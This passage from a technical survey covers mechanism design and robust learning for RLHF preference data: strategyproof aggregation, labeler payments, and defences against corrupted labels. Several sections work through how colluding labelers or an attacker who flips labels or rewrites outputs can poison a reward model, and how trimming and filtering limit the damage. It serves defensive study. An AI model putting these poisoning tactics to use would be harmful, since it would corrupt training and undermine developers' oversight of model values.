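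The method probably does better than this. The factor k appears because the proof replaces one labeler's estimate at a time and adds up the k possible changes. But the median of k numbers can't move further than the largest error among them, so when the features are uncorrelated in the data and all labelers judge similar comparisons, a factor of √d can replace k. Even without either factor, √(d/n) is about 0.5 for Community Alignment, and a developer would need 1,500 comparisons from each labeler to bring it down to 0.1. The incentive gap also depends on √(d/n), so these guarantees offer little to a developer whose many labelers each answer a few dozen questions, and more to one with a small panel that answers thousands.

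Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the method to multi-step tasks, in which labelers compare whole sequences of actions. The guarantees take the same form.

### Menus and votes on single queries

Wojtowicz and colleagues set estimation aside and ask which rules would be strategyproof if labelers reported their preferences directly. As before, their model chooses between pairs of options, which they call queries. They summarise everything the model does in one vector, its impact. For each query, take the difference in features between the two options and multiply it by how much more often than half the time the model chooses the first. The impact is the average of these products over all queries. A person's welfare, measured against a model that tosses a coin on every query, is her reward parameter times the impact:

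welfare of labeler i = θᵢ · impact

Two models with the same impact therefore leave everyone equally well off, even if they answer some queries differently.

Wojtowicz and colleagues first adapt a general test for strategyproofness from economics. A rule is strategyproof if and only if, for each labeler, the other labelers' reports determine a menu of possible impacts that she can't add to, and the rule always selects the item she likes best.

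In the formality example, when the other two labelers report −0.2 and −0.3, the median gives the third labeler a menu with one item, an informal model, because nothing she reports can change the direction. When they report −0.2 and 0.4, her menu has both directions, and she gets the one she reports. Under the mean, her menu always has both directions, because she can get either by reporting a large enough number. But if she honestly reports 0.4 when the others report −0.2 and −0.3, she gets an informal model, which she doesn't want, so the mean fails the test.

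A developer can use the menus to check a rule but not to find a good one. Even for lotteries over a short list of outcomes, economists have no explicit description of every strategyproof rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore use a family of rules called voting by issues. For each query, the developer looks only at which option each labeler prefers. The developer can combine these votes by any rule under which an extra vote for an option never makes the model less likely to choose it and a unanimous vote always wins. The developer could use a simple majority, require two-thirds for certain options, or give some labelers more votes than others. A labeler's welfare is a sum over queries, and she cannot gain on any query by voting against the option she prefers. Exaggeration has no effect because the developer ignores how strong her preferences are.

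Much like the box assumption, these rules avoid the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem by splitting the problem into separate two-way choices, though with one per query instead of one per feature. They suit a model that decides which of two patients gets a kidney, but a chatbot chooses among a huge number of possible answers to each prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved the 1/k limit with only one such prompt.

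### A random dictator in a single model

Random dictatorship, with a fresh draw for each query, is one of these voting rules and is therefore strategyproof. The developer can give some labelers a higher chance of being the dictator, but must set these probabilities before seeing any reports. Otherwise, a labeler could lie to raise her own probability.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can replace the lottery, so the developer doesn't have to train a separate model for each labeler and switch between them at random. Suppose there is only one query, and two of three equally weighted labelers prefer the first option. The lottery chooses that option two-thirds of the time, and so does a model that gives it a reward 0.69 higher than the other and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula. With many queries, one reward parameter usually can't match the lottery on each of them. But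 some parameter always matches the lottery's overall impact, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, and matching the impact is enough to give every labeler the same expected welfare. An exact match may be impossible when labelers are unanimous, because the model would need an infinite reward difference to choose one option every time.

Random dictatorship, like the median, ignores strength of preference, and this can greatly reduce welfare. Suppose nine labelers each prefer option A by 1 and a tenth prefers option B by 10. Always choosing B is best for the group and leaves its members 0.05 better off on average than a coin toss would. A random dictator chooses A nine times out of ten, which leaves them 0.04 worse off on average than a coin toss would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any choice of probabilities, some preferences make the lottery's share of the best possible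 welfare arbitrarily small. The floor of 1/k doesn't apply here, because labelers can lose as well as gain relative to the coin toss.

The strategyproof rules in this section protect only against labelers who act alone. Suppose three labelers vote by median on two features that each run from −1 to 1.

| | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Value if all are honest | Value after the trade |
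|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Labeler 2 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Labeler 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

Honest reports set both features low. If the first two labelers agree to report (1, 1), both medians turn positive. Each gives up a little on the feature she hardly cares about and gains a lot on the other, while total welfare falls from 0.2 to −0.2. The same trade works under majority voting on two queries and under random dictatorship, where each labeler's report helps the other if the developer draws it. Legislators make such trades openly, but labelers would need a way to find each other and some reason for trust, because either could gain by breaking the deal.

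### Losses measured on human choices

Data on real preferences give some idea of what usually happens, as opposed to the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the four sets of human choices described earlier to calculate how much welfare a random dictatorship with equal probabilities would lose compared with the model that maximises average welfare. The table gives this loss as a share of that model's gain over a coin toss. It also gives the average split of opinion on a query, calculated from the average majority margins they report.

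| Choices | Average split on a query | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83% to 17% | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers (Community Alignment) | 80% to 20% | 26.0% |
| Charitable food deliveries | 76% to 24% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems (Moral Machine) | 71% to 29% | 41.8% |

A loss of 26% is far below the worst case, which with thousands of labelers is a loss of nearly all the welfare. The damaging pattern, in which a few people care intensely and almost everyone else leans slightly the other way, doesn't dominate any of the four datasets.

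The loss rises as opinion becomes more evenly split, because a random dictator sides with the minority more often. If every query in Community Alignment split labelers 80% to 20% and everyone cared equally, the loss would be 40%. The real figure is lower partly because some queries are close to unanimous, and the loss on those is almost zero.

Agreement about values doesn't guarantee a small loss. The loss was higher for the food data than for chatbot answers, even though people in the food data differed mainly in the strength of their preferences. Two people who both care about a recipient's poverty and distance can still choose differently when the poorer recipient is further away.

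These percentages are rough, partly because the food data come from only 19 people. The calculation also treats each person's fitted parameter as her true preferences, and for the trolley problems the fit was poor. The fitted model correctly predicted 60% of the choices held back for testing, and by a standard score its probabilities were worse than assigning 50% to every choice. Such errors tend to make people look more different from one another than they are, so the 41.8% may be too high. The method also treats consistency as a sign of strong feeling, so a careful labeler counts for more than a careless one who feels just as strongly.

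A majority vote on each query is also strategyproof, and it would lose no welfare on queries where everyone cares equally. But people who are usually in the minority would rarely get their way. Random dictatorship gives them a share of the decisions. In all four datasets, when labelers choose decisively, it spreads welfare more evenly across people than ordinary RLHF or the welfare-maximising model does.

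Even so, some Community Alignment labelers would be worse off under the random dictatorship than under a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to prevent this by maximising average welfare subject to a minimum for each person. In their data, most of the welfare that everyone else loses comes from protecting a small number of people. The minimum also weakens the incentive to be honest. The developer has to give extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it, so a labeler can gain weight by reporting preferences that make her look worse off than she is.

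## Paying labelers for honest and careful answers

The rules in the last section work on labelers who care what the finished model does. A labeler who doesn't care mainly wants to finish quickly, and under a median or a random dictatorship she loses nothing by answering at random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between labelers who misreport to sway the combined result and those who answer at random because careful reading takes effort. The second kind may be common. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting survey-takers and labelers, admit to using language models for open-ended questions.

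The developer can use payments to encourage both honesty and care. It can charge labelers for their influence on the model, or pay them for answers that show care.

### Charging for influence

When one party pulls a shared model toward its own preferences, a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment charges that party for the loss it causes the others. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG payments to groups that share the cost of fine-tuning one model, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals in a city.

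Suppose a legal department and a sales department buy a model together, and the provider can make it formal, balanced or chatty. The table gives the value of each version in thousands of dollars.

| | Formal | Balanced | Chatty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to legal | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Value to sales | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 90 | 50 |

If both departments report honestly, the provider picks the balanced model. If there is no charge, legal can claim that the balanced model is worth only 20 to it. The reported totals are then 70 for the formal model, 60 for the balanced model and 50 for the third, so the provider picks the formal model. Legal gets 60 instead of 50, and sales gets 10 instead of 40.

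VCG payments make this lie a bad deal. Without legal, sales would have had the chatty model, worth 50. When legal is honest, sales gets 40, so legal pays 10 and comes out 40 ahead. When legal lies, sales gets 10, so legal pays 40 and comes out only 20 ahead. Sales also pays 10 under honest reporting, because legal would otherwise have had the formal model. In general,

charge to a party = the most the others could have had without it − what the others get from the chosen model.

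After paying the charge, a party is left with the total value of the chosen model minus the most value the others could have had without that party. Its report can't change the amount subtracted, and reporting honestly leads the provider to choose the model with the highest total value.

Sun and colleagues extend this to a provider that also penalises drift from the earlier model, by counting the penalty as one of the losses a group can cause. They prove that without payments, a group that isn't indifferent and values every output at least slightly can always gain from some lie, whatever the others report. With the charge, honesty is each group's best choice whatever the others report, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. This holds regardless of what groups believe about one another, but it assumes that each group can put a monetary value on the model.

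They also tried the charge on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model. One simulated group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without payments, a group did better by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group, but with payments, honesty did best in every setting they report. They tested only those two kinds of lie, and they chose from a short list of blended models instead of training a new one for each report.

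The provider needs one extra training run per group to find out what the model would have been like without that group. Stopping those runs early saves money, and honesty is still each group's best strategy, but the provider may owe a group money. Errors in measuring preferences matter little. If the provider's figure for each output is within 0.01 of what a group reported, a group of 50 people can gain at most 1 in total by lying, on a scale where each person's favourite output is worth at most 1.

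Collusion is a bigger problem. Suppose two of three departments each claim the formal model is worth a million dollars to them. The provider would still pick it if either one dropped out, so neither changes the outcome on its own. Neither therefore pays anything, and the third department bears the whole loss.

These charges suit firms that buy a model together, since they are few and expect to pay. Hired labelers expect to be paid. The developer could subtract each labeler's charge from a flat fee, which would give her the same incentives as the charge alone, but it would need to know how the model would have turned out without each of several thousand people. Removing nearly any one labeler would barely change the model, so her charge would be close to zero and would give her no reason to read carefully if she was bored. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference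 Aggregation* (2024) nevertheless proposes such charges for individual labelers. It acknowledges that most RLHF projects don't impose them, and its proposal is aimed at public agencies that could collect them as a tax.

### Paying for agreement

To pay labelers for careful work, the developer needs some evidence of it, but most comparisons have no answer key. Peer prediction instead compares each labeler's answers with those of other labelers. The simplest version pays a labeler $1 whenever she and another labeler give the same answer to the same question. But labelers who all answer "first" every time always agree with each other, so they earn more than careful labelers without doing any work.

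The economists' correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) credits it to Dasgupta and Ghosh. The developer also compares the labeler's answer to one question with her peer's answer to a different question, and deducts $1 if they match. In the table, careful labelers agree on 75% of questions and answer "first" half the time.

| What all labelers do | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Simple pay | Corrected pay |
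|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer carefully and honestly | 75% | 50% | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| Always answer "first" | 100% | 100% | $1.00 | $0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | $0.50 | $0 |
| Always pick the longer output | 100% | 50% | $1.00 | $0.50 |

The correction removes the reward for always answering "first", but the stakes still have to cover the cost of the work. If careful reading costs a labeler 10 cents per question, the corrected pay of 25 cents leaves her 15 cents ahead. If it costs her 50 cents, the developer has to raise the $1 to more than $2. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) sets payments for reviewers on the same principle, so that everyone earns nothing if nobody makes an effort, and careful reviewers earn more than their effort costs.

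The correction treats different questions as unrelated and alike in advance. Comparisons of outputs are often related, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this into a payment. Labeler 1 compares A with B, labeler 2 compares C with B, and labeler 3 compares C with A. Write s = 1 for "the first is better" and s = −1 for "the second is better". Labeler 1 then receives

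s₁ × s₂ − s₁ × s₃.

If labeler 1 honestly prefers A to B, A is probably strong and B is probably weak. Labeler 2 is therefore likely to prefer C to B, which earns labeler 1 a payment of 1, and labeler 3 is likely to prefer A to C, which earns her another 1. If everyone answers "first", she gets 1 − 1 = 0. If all rankings of the three outputs are equally likely and each labeler picks the better output 75% of the time, honest labelers earn 0.17 on average.

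Honest labeling is labeler 1's best strategy only if she expects the others to be honest and to rank the answers roughly as she does. A labeler with unusual tastes may know that the others rank them differently. Suppose she prefers chatty answers and knows that 80% of her peers prefer formal ones. With the corrected $1 payment, she on average loses 30 cents per question by labeling honestly and earns 30 cents by labeling falsely, so the payment itself leads her to give false labels.

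Recent work relaxes some of the requirements about beliefs, but not this one. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask labelers to rank several outputs and pay them for each pair that they and a peer put in the same order, without any correction. They prove that honesty is best when each labeler thinks a peer is more likely than not to agree with her on any given pair, even if some labelers are more accurate than others. When peers are honest, honesty also beats other strategies for labelers who dislike risk. A developer can defeat the lazy strategy of answering "first" by shuffling the outputs separately for each labeler, so that labelers can't coordinate on the order. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) allows participants to start with different beliefs and finds that peer prediction stays approximately truthful if the pool is large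 and representative.

Shuffling doesn't stop labelers from coordinating on something they can all see. In the last row of the table, labelers who always pick the longer output earn twice as much as honest ones. They don't need to talk to one another if the shortcut is obvious. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, under several peer-prediction schemes, labelers can all earn more by agreeing on a shared signal that takes little effort to observe than by working honestly. Labelers could also collude by reversing every answer. In the formula from *Carrot and Stick*, both factors in each product then change sign, so they earn the same as they would for honest answers.

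Labelers can also agree without doing the work by pasting the same question into the same chatbot, which will tend to give them similar answers. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) therefore proposes scoring labelers on how well they agree after accounting for the AI's answers. Labelers who only copy the AI then earn nothing for agreeing, but the developer needs to know roughly which AI answers they would have copied.

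### Effort that the developer cannot see

Economists use principal-agent models for situations in which one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, and can't see how hard the agent works. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, build one in which the labeler chooses both how much effort to make and whether to report honestly. It keeps the assumptions about choice that developers already make when they fit a reward model. They name three properties that a payment scheme should have:

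- **Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility.** An uninformed equilibrium is a state in which everyone answers without looking and nobody gains by starting to look. A good scheme shouldn't have one.
- **ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility.** In the usual sense of the term, a labeler who expects the others to be honest can gain almost nothing by lying, with ω as the allowance.
- **Effort competitiveness.** As the name suggests, this concerns whether careful work pays well enough compared with careless work.

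They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three properties. The paper offers a model and defines the properties, but doesn't yet prove that the scheme has them. The second property also depends on what labelers believe about one another. It covers only one labeler changing her behaviour at a time, so it wouldn't rule out a group agreeing on a lie.

A developer can avoid relying on peers by including golden questions, whose answers it already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a contract with a base wage and a bonus for passing a test on n such questions. In one version of their model, a labeler reads some comparisons carefully and tosses a coin on the rest:

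chance of choosing the first output = 1/2 + attention × (p − 1/2),

where attention is the share that she reads carefully and p is the chance that a careful labeler would choose the first output. She picks the level of attention that gives her the best trade-off between expected pay and effort.

A bonus for passing a quality check encourages a labeler to do just enough to pass. Suppose there are 100 golden questions with obvious answers and the pass mark is 80. If she tosses a coin on one question in five, she gets about 90 right and passes more than 99% of the time. With more golden questions, she could aim even closer to the pass mark. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares this bonus with pay that rises steadily with the measured quality of her work. Increasing the number of checked questions from 25 to 100 reduces the developer's loss from not seeing her effort by a little over half under the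 bonus, but by three-quarters under the steadily rising pay.

Labelers need some idea of how the test works, but they don't need particular beliefs about one another. They also mustn't be able to spot the golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using comparisons that look ordinary and have near-certain answers, which they find with an existing reward model. In their experiment with 90 labelers on Prolific, these questions separated accurate labelers from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option", though sorting labelers is easier than making them work harder. Colluding labelers can share a list of golden questions, so the developer needs plenty of them. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest a few tens to a hundred.

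Questions with near-certain answers test whether a labeler is paying attention, but they can't show whether she answers honestly where people disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* suggests asking a labeler some questions twice and measuring how often she agrees with herself. This doesn't penalise unusual tastes, but a labeler who always picks the longer output would pass. It also works poorly on close calls. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest labeler facing a reward difference of 1 repeats her answer only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for one who answers at random.

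Dropping inconsistent labelers can also change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's judgement about harm on 18.6% of prompts. The removed labelers' errors therefore did not cancel out, but the remaining labelers may also have had different views from those removed.

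Many labeling tools now show an AI's suggested answer for the labeler to confirm or correct, which makes effort harder to reward. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, point out that checking raises the labeler's pay only when the suggestion is wrong. Suppose checking catches every mistake and takes effort that the labeler values at 10 cents. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the developer has to pay $1 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the developer has to pay $10. They prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, including ordinary golden questions and checks against other labelers, the necessary pay grows without limit as the AI improves.

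One way to reward labelers for checking the AI's work is to plant mistakes. If the developer shows a deliberately wrong suggestion on 5% of tasks and pays a $2 bonus for each one the labeler corrects, checking earns her an average of 10 cents per task, however good the AI is. This works only if she can't tell the planted mistakes from real ones. The tasks also need correct answers, so with preference labels the method can reward attention when one response is clearly better, but not honesty about matters of taste.

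### Influence instead of money

Developers can also reward labelers with a greater say in the model. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study a developer that collects feedback in repeated rounds. Each labeler reports a probability that one output is better, and the developer averages the reports using a weight for each labeler. It then learns which output customers actually preferred and updates the weights:

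new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where α sets how fast the weights change. The squared error is the square of the gap between the reported probability and the result, which is 1 if customers preferred the output and 0 if they didn't.

A labeler minimizes her expected squared error by reporting the probability she believes. One who believes that an output has a 70% chance of being preferred expects a squared error of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. With five labelers, 100 rounds and the α that Hao and Duan recommend, her weight ends up about three times as large if she is honest as if she exaggerates this way. They prove that the developer's total excess error over T rounds, compared with following the best single labeler from the start, grows only as √T. The excess per round therefore shrinks toward zero, which it doesn't do with equal weights.

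The median was strategyproof in the last section, but it fails in this model because each labeler now wants the developer to use their own report. Each labeler therefore tries to guess the median, and they may all report the same arbitrary number.

Hao and Duan assume that a labeler wants as much weight as possible and treats her own preference as the probability that customers will agree. If she knows that customers disagree with her, she gains weight by predicting their preference instead of reporting her own, so the method collects forecasts of what customers want. The method also doesn't account for what she might do with her weight. A labeler with political aims could build up weight by answering honestly on cooking and then use it on a few political questions. Colluding doesn't raise anyone's weight directly, because each labeler's update depends only on her own reports and the results,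 but a group could build up weight and use it together.

The method also requires a way to check the answers. In a follow-up, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) restrict it to questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road was congested, which pavement sensors can later confirm. The guarantee still holds if those checks contain limited errors. Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such source of truth.

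Unpaid users are the hardest to check. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, but the developer can't use golden questions or repeats because it can't choose the user's prompts or ask for a second answer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two responses with models of unequal quality. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's response 70% of the time, a user who picks it about 70% of the time is probably reading, and one who picks it about 50% of the time is probably clicking at random. Telling them apart takes many choices, because chance alone typically moves a user's share by 11 percentage points over 20 comparisons and by 5 over 100.

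Their algorithm first guesses how attentiveness varies across users, then uses each user's choices to estimate that user's attentiveness, and revises the first guess to match. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle, and the developer trains only on labels from users who appear attentive. Because the method offers users no reward, it needs no assumptions about their beliefs. The main analysis does assume that the stronger model's win rate is known and is the same for every attentive user. Without some such knowledge, the developer can't tell from the data whether a user is fully attentive and prefers the stronger model 60% of the time, or would always prefer it but makes only a fifth of her choices attentively.

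A careful user who likes the weaker model's style looks careless, so the developer's filter discards her labels. A group of users who want to steer the model can pass the filter by choosing the better response on most prompts and lying on the few they care about.

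## The adversarial account: a limited share of the data may be anything

In the adversarial account, the developer can protect the model from such a group without knowing what the group wants. If at most a share ε of the data is false, a robust training method guarantees a limit on how far the policy falls short of the best one, whichever entries are false and whatever they contain.

This guarantee is useful because developers seldom know why their data are wrong. Suppose that in a file of 100,000 comparisons, an intruder rewrote 300 labels, a software fault swapped the two answers in another 400, and bored workers clicked at random on 600. A random click agrees with an honest label about half the time, so the workers add about 300 false labels, for a total of about 1,000. Setting ε to 1% covers all of them. A strategyproof rule would not address the software fault, and payments for careful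 work would help only with the bored workers.

In the adversarial account, only the number of false entries matters, so 500 colluding labelers who each give two false labels can do no more harm than one script that changes 1,000 labels. The developer therefore doesn't need to know who gave which label, unlike with the Pessimistic Median of MLEs.

The guarantee depends on the limit on ε, the corrupted share of the data. If a fault swaps every answer in the file, ε is 1 and the guarantee is empty. No method could detect the fault from the file alone, because the swapped labels would look like honest labels from people with the opposite tastes.

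### Three models of contamination

Researchers use the word "corruption" for several models, which differ in how much control they give the source of the false labels. In the mildest, every label flips with the same known probability, independently of everything else. If that probability is 10%, an output that honest labelers would choose 73% of the time wins 68.4% of its recorded comparisons. A developer can recover the original 73% by calculating (68.4 − 10) / (100 − 20). This takes more comparisons than clean data would for the same accuracy, but the error shrinks toward zero as comparisons are added.

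In Huber's harsher 1964 model, each entry comes from a bad source with probability ε and from honest labeling otherwise. The bad entries can be anything, but they can't depend on the honest ones, and which entries are bad is random. Under strong contamination, an attacker reads the finished dataset and then rewrites up to a share ε of it, so he can choose the changes that do the most damage.

The earlier example with four outputs shows the difference. Honest labelers choose A over B in 52.5% of comparisons, and someone wants B to win.

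| Contamination at a rate of 3% | Recorded share for A |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| Each label flips with probability 3% | 52.3% |
| A bad source that always answers B replaces 3% of entries at random | 50.9% |
| An attacker changes 3 labels in every 100 from A to B | 49.5% |

Only the strong attacker reverses the majority. Nearly half of the bad source's labels change nothing because they replace honest labels that were already B.

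Mandal and colleagues call their assumption "Huber contamination", but their attacker inspects the data before choosing what to modify, which makes it the strong kind. Their guarantees also cover Huber's own model if the developer sets ε slightly higher to allow for chance variation in the number of bad entries. With 100,000 comparisons, each with a 1% chance of coming from a bad source, that number will usually be between about 940 and 1,060. The guarantees also cover random flips, but a developer who knows the flip rate can do better by correcting for it.

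The attacker can rewrite the outputs as well as the labels, which is often more damaging. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the outputs differ by 1 in formality, and labelers chose the more formal one 73 times. The fitted weight on formality is 0.99. If the attacker flips one of those 73 labels, the weight falls to 0.94. If he also rewrites the outputs in that comparison so that they differ by 100 in formality, the weight falls to about −0.01. Even a small positive weight would make the flipped label nearly impossible under the model, so the fitted weight ends up near zero even though 72 of the other 99 labels favor the more formal output.

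### Cleaning the features and trimming the labels

Mandal and colleagues presented their defence in 2025 at AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics. The developer splits the data at random, so that different stages use separate records, and then does the following:

1. Remove entries with suspicious features.
2. Fit the reward parameter to the share 1 − ε of the comparisons that it can explain best.
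3. If the data don't cover every direction well, build a confidence set around the fitted parameter and choose pessimistically from it.
4. Pass the reward to an offline learning method that itself tolerates corruption, and use the policy that it returns.

The first stage begins with whitening. The developer estimates the spread of the feature differences in each direction, using an estimator that a few false entries can't distort much, and rescales the differences so that honest comparisons spread about equally in all directions. A filter then removes entries that make the spread in some direction too large. The recorded difference of 100 would stand out. The remaining data are stable, which means that removing any further share ε would barely change their average or their spread in any direction.

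The second stage, trimmed maximum likelihood, replaces ordinary fitting:

fitted θ = the θ that maximises [ the maximum, over subsets S with a share 1 − ε of the data, of the total log-probability of the labels in S ]

The developer can't try every subset, because 100,000 comparisons have far too many subsets of 99,000. Mandal and colleagues alternate between two easy steps. They keep the share 1 − ε of the comparisons whose labels are most probable under the current θ, then refit θ to those comparisons. They choose from the whole dataset each round, so a comparison dropped in one round can return in the next. They stop when a round improves the fit by less than ε². The procedure may miss the best subset, but they prove that the result is good enough for their guarantees.

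In the next example, formality has a true weight of 1. The two outputs differ in formality by 4 in 100 of the comparisons and by 1 in the other 100. The attacker can change 4 of the 200 labels, so ε is 2% and the developer drops the 4 least probable labels.

| | Formal output wins, difference of 4 | Formal output wins, difference of 1 | Ordinary fit | Trimmed fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | 98 | 73 | 0.98 | 1.23 |
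| Attacker flips 4 labels where the difference is 4 | 94 | 73 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Attacker flips 4 labels where the difference is 1 | 98 | 69 | 0.91 | 1.11 |

In the second row, ordinary fitting gives a weight of 0.75. Under that weight, the less formal output wins with a probability of 5% when the difference is 4 and 32% when it is 1. The developer therefore drops four of the six upsets in the first group and refits, getting a weight of 0.98. The same four are still the least probable, so the procedure stops.

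The developer doesn't know which of the six upsets are false, and may well drop the two honest ones and keep two false ones. Since the labels are identical, this makes no difference to the fit. But trimming removes improbable labels whether or not anyone has tampered with them, so it does some harm when the data is clean. In the first row, all four dropped labels are honest, and losing them makes labelers seem more decisive than they are, which raises the weight to 1.23.

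A more careful attacker might falsify labels where the outputs differ little, as in the third row. Upsets are common in those comparisons, so trimming can't pick out the false labels. They also do less damage, since even the ordinary fit falls only to 0.91. A false label that would move the fit far is usually improbable, and trimming removes improbable labels first. The false labels that survive have a limited effect and make up at most a share ε of the data.

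Trimming alone can't deal with rewritten outputs. In the earlier example, if the first fit includes the comparison with a recorded difference of 100, the fitted weight is −0.01. Under that weight, the false entry has a probability of 77%, higher than any honest entry, so trimming keeps it and drops an honest label. The next fit hardly changes. The filter has to remove such entries before trimming begins.

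### A robust learner and the first guarantee

Even a perfectly fitted reward isn't enough for a task with several steps. Suppose an assistant can ask a clarifying question before it answers. To decide whether the question is worth asking, the developer needs to know how users tend to reply, which it learns from the same records the attacker may have rewritten.

Mandal and colleagues therefore use an existing method for robust offline learning as a subroutine. It takes a reward parameter and a dataset of which at most a share ε is corrupted, and returns a policy and an estimate of how good it is, with a bound on the error. They mainly use R-LSVI, a 2022 method that works backwards from the last step of the task and uses robust regression to estimate the value of each situation. Replacing it with a better learner would improve the overall guarantee.

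The strength of the guarantee depends on coverage. If only 1% of comparisons involve outputs that differ in humour, an attacker who can alter 1% of the data can rewrite all of them and choose the weight on humour. Uniform coverage means that honest comparisons vary by at least ξ in every direction, and Mandal and colleagues require ξ to be at least five times ε.

The developer then needs no confidence set. It trims, fits θ and calls the robust learner once. In the proof, the honest comparisons pull the fitted parameter toward the truth, and under uniform coverage this pull grows in proportion to the parameter's distance from the truth in every direction. The false entries that survive filtering and trimming can pull it away with a force of roughly ε. The two pulls balance at a distance of roughly ε, so the policy's suboptimality is also roughly ε.

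More exactly, the bound is proportional to

ε × e^(√ln(1/ε)),

leaving out the dependence on how confident the developer wants to be. Mandal and colleagues write this as ε^(1−o(1)), because the extra factor grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε. It is 8.6 when ε is 1% and 21 when ε is 0.01%. Reducing the corrupted share a hundredfold therefore reduces the bound about fortyfold.

### Weaker coverage and larger errors

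Real datasets rarely cover every direction. Mandal and colleagues also study a weaker condition, a low relative condition number, which concerns only the policy that the developer wants to match. In every direction of feature space, that policy's outputs may differ from a reference policy's outputs by at most a fixed multiple of how much the outputs in the dataset differ from each other. If neither policy ever tells jokes, the dataset doesn't need comparisons of jokes.

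The fitted θ may now be far from the truth in the directions that the data cover badly, so the developer needs a confidence set. It contains every θ whose average log-probability for the labels is within

6εH√d + 2(d/N) × log(HN/δ)

of the fitted parameter's, where N is the number of comparisons, H the number of steps in the task, d the number of features and δ the accepted chance of failure. The first term allows for corruption and the second for limited data.

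The log-probability is quite flat near its peak, so a small allowance permits large errors. If two outputs are equally good, a model that wrongly puts their rewards 0.28 apart lowers the average log-probability by only 0.01. In general, an allowance proportional to ε permits reward errors proportional to √ε. When ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, which is ten times as large as ε.

The search for a pessimistic policy can increase the error further. Instead of calculating the worst case for every policy, the developer looks for the θ in the confidence set that makes the best achievable reward, relative to the reference policy, as low as possible. With linear rewards, both searches give the same worst-case value. The second is easier because the best achievable reward is a convex function of θ. Its graph is shaped like a bowl, so the developer can follow the slope down to the minimum.

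To do so, it needs the slope, but R-LSVI returns only a policy and an estimated value. The developer can estimate the slope by nudging θ in random directions and seeing how the value changes. Suppose ε is 0.01, so each value estimate may be off by about √ε = 0.1. With a nudge of 0.1, the error in the slope is about 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. A larger nudge reduces this error, but it also blurs the shape of the bowl by an amount proportional to the nudge. The best compromise is a nudge of about ε^(1/4) = 0.32, which makes both errors about 0.32.

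Mandal and colleagues avoid the extra loss with a new robust learner that returns the slope directly. Under a linear reward, a policy's value is θ times the average features of its outputs, so the slope with respect to θ is those average features. If a policy's average formality is 0.6, raising the weight on formality by 0.1 raises its value by 0.06. Because the developer no longer divides a noisy difference by a small change in θ, the final error stays proportional to √ε.

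This learner requires a bounded generalized coverage ratio in addition to a low relative condition number. The ratio resembles the earlier coverage coefficient but penalises thin coverage more heavily, because it uses the inverse square of the data's spread in each direction instead of the inverse. A spread of 0.01 therefore counts as 10,000 instead of 100. Mandal and colleagues note that robust learning from ordinary numerical rewards achieves √ε with a low relative condition number alone. They leave open whether learning from preferences can do the same.

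The table shows how the three guarantees depend on ε. It leaves out all the other factors.

| What the data must cover | Growth of the bound | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction (uniform coverage) | close to ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The target policy (low relative condition number) | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| The target policy, under both conditions | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |

To reduce the error by a factor of 10, a developer would have to cut the corrupted share by a factor of about 10 in the first case, 10,000 in the second and 100 in the third.

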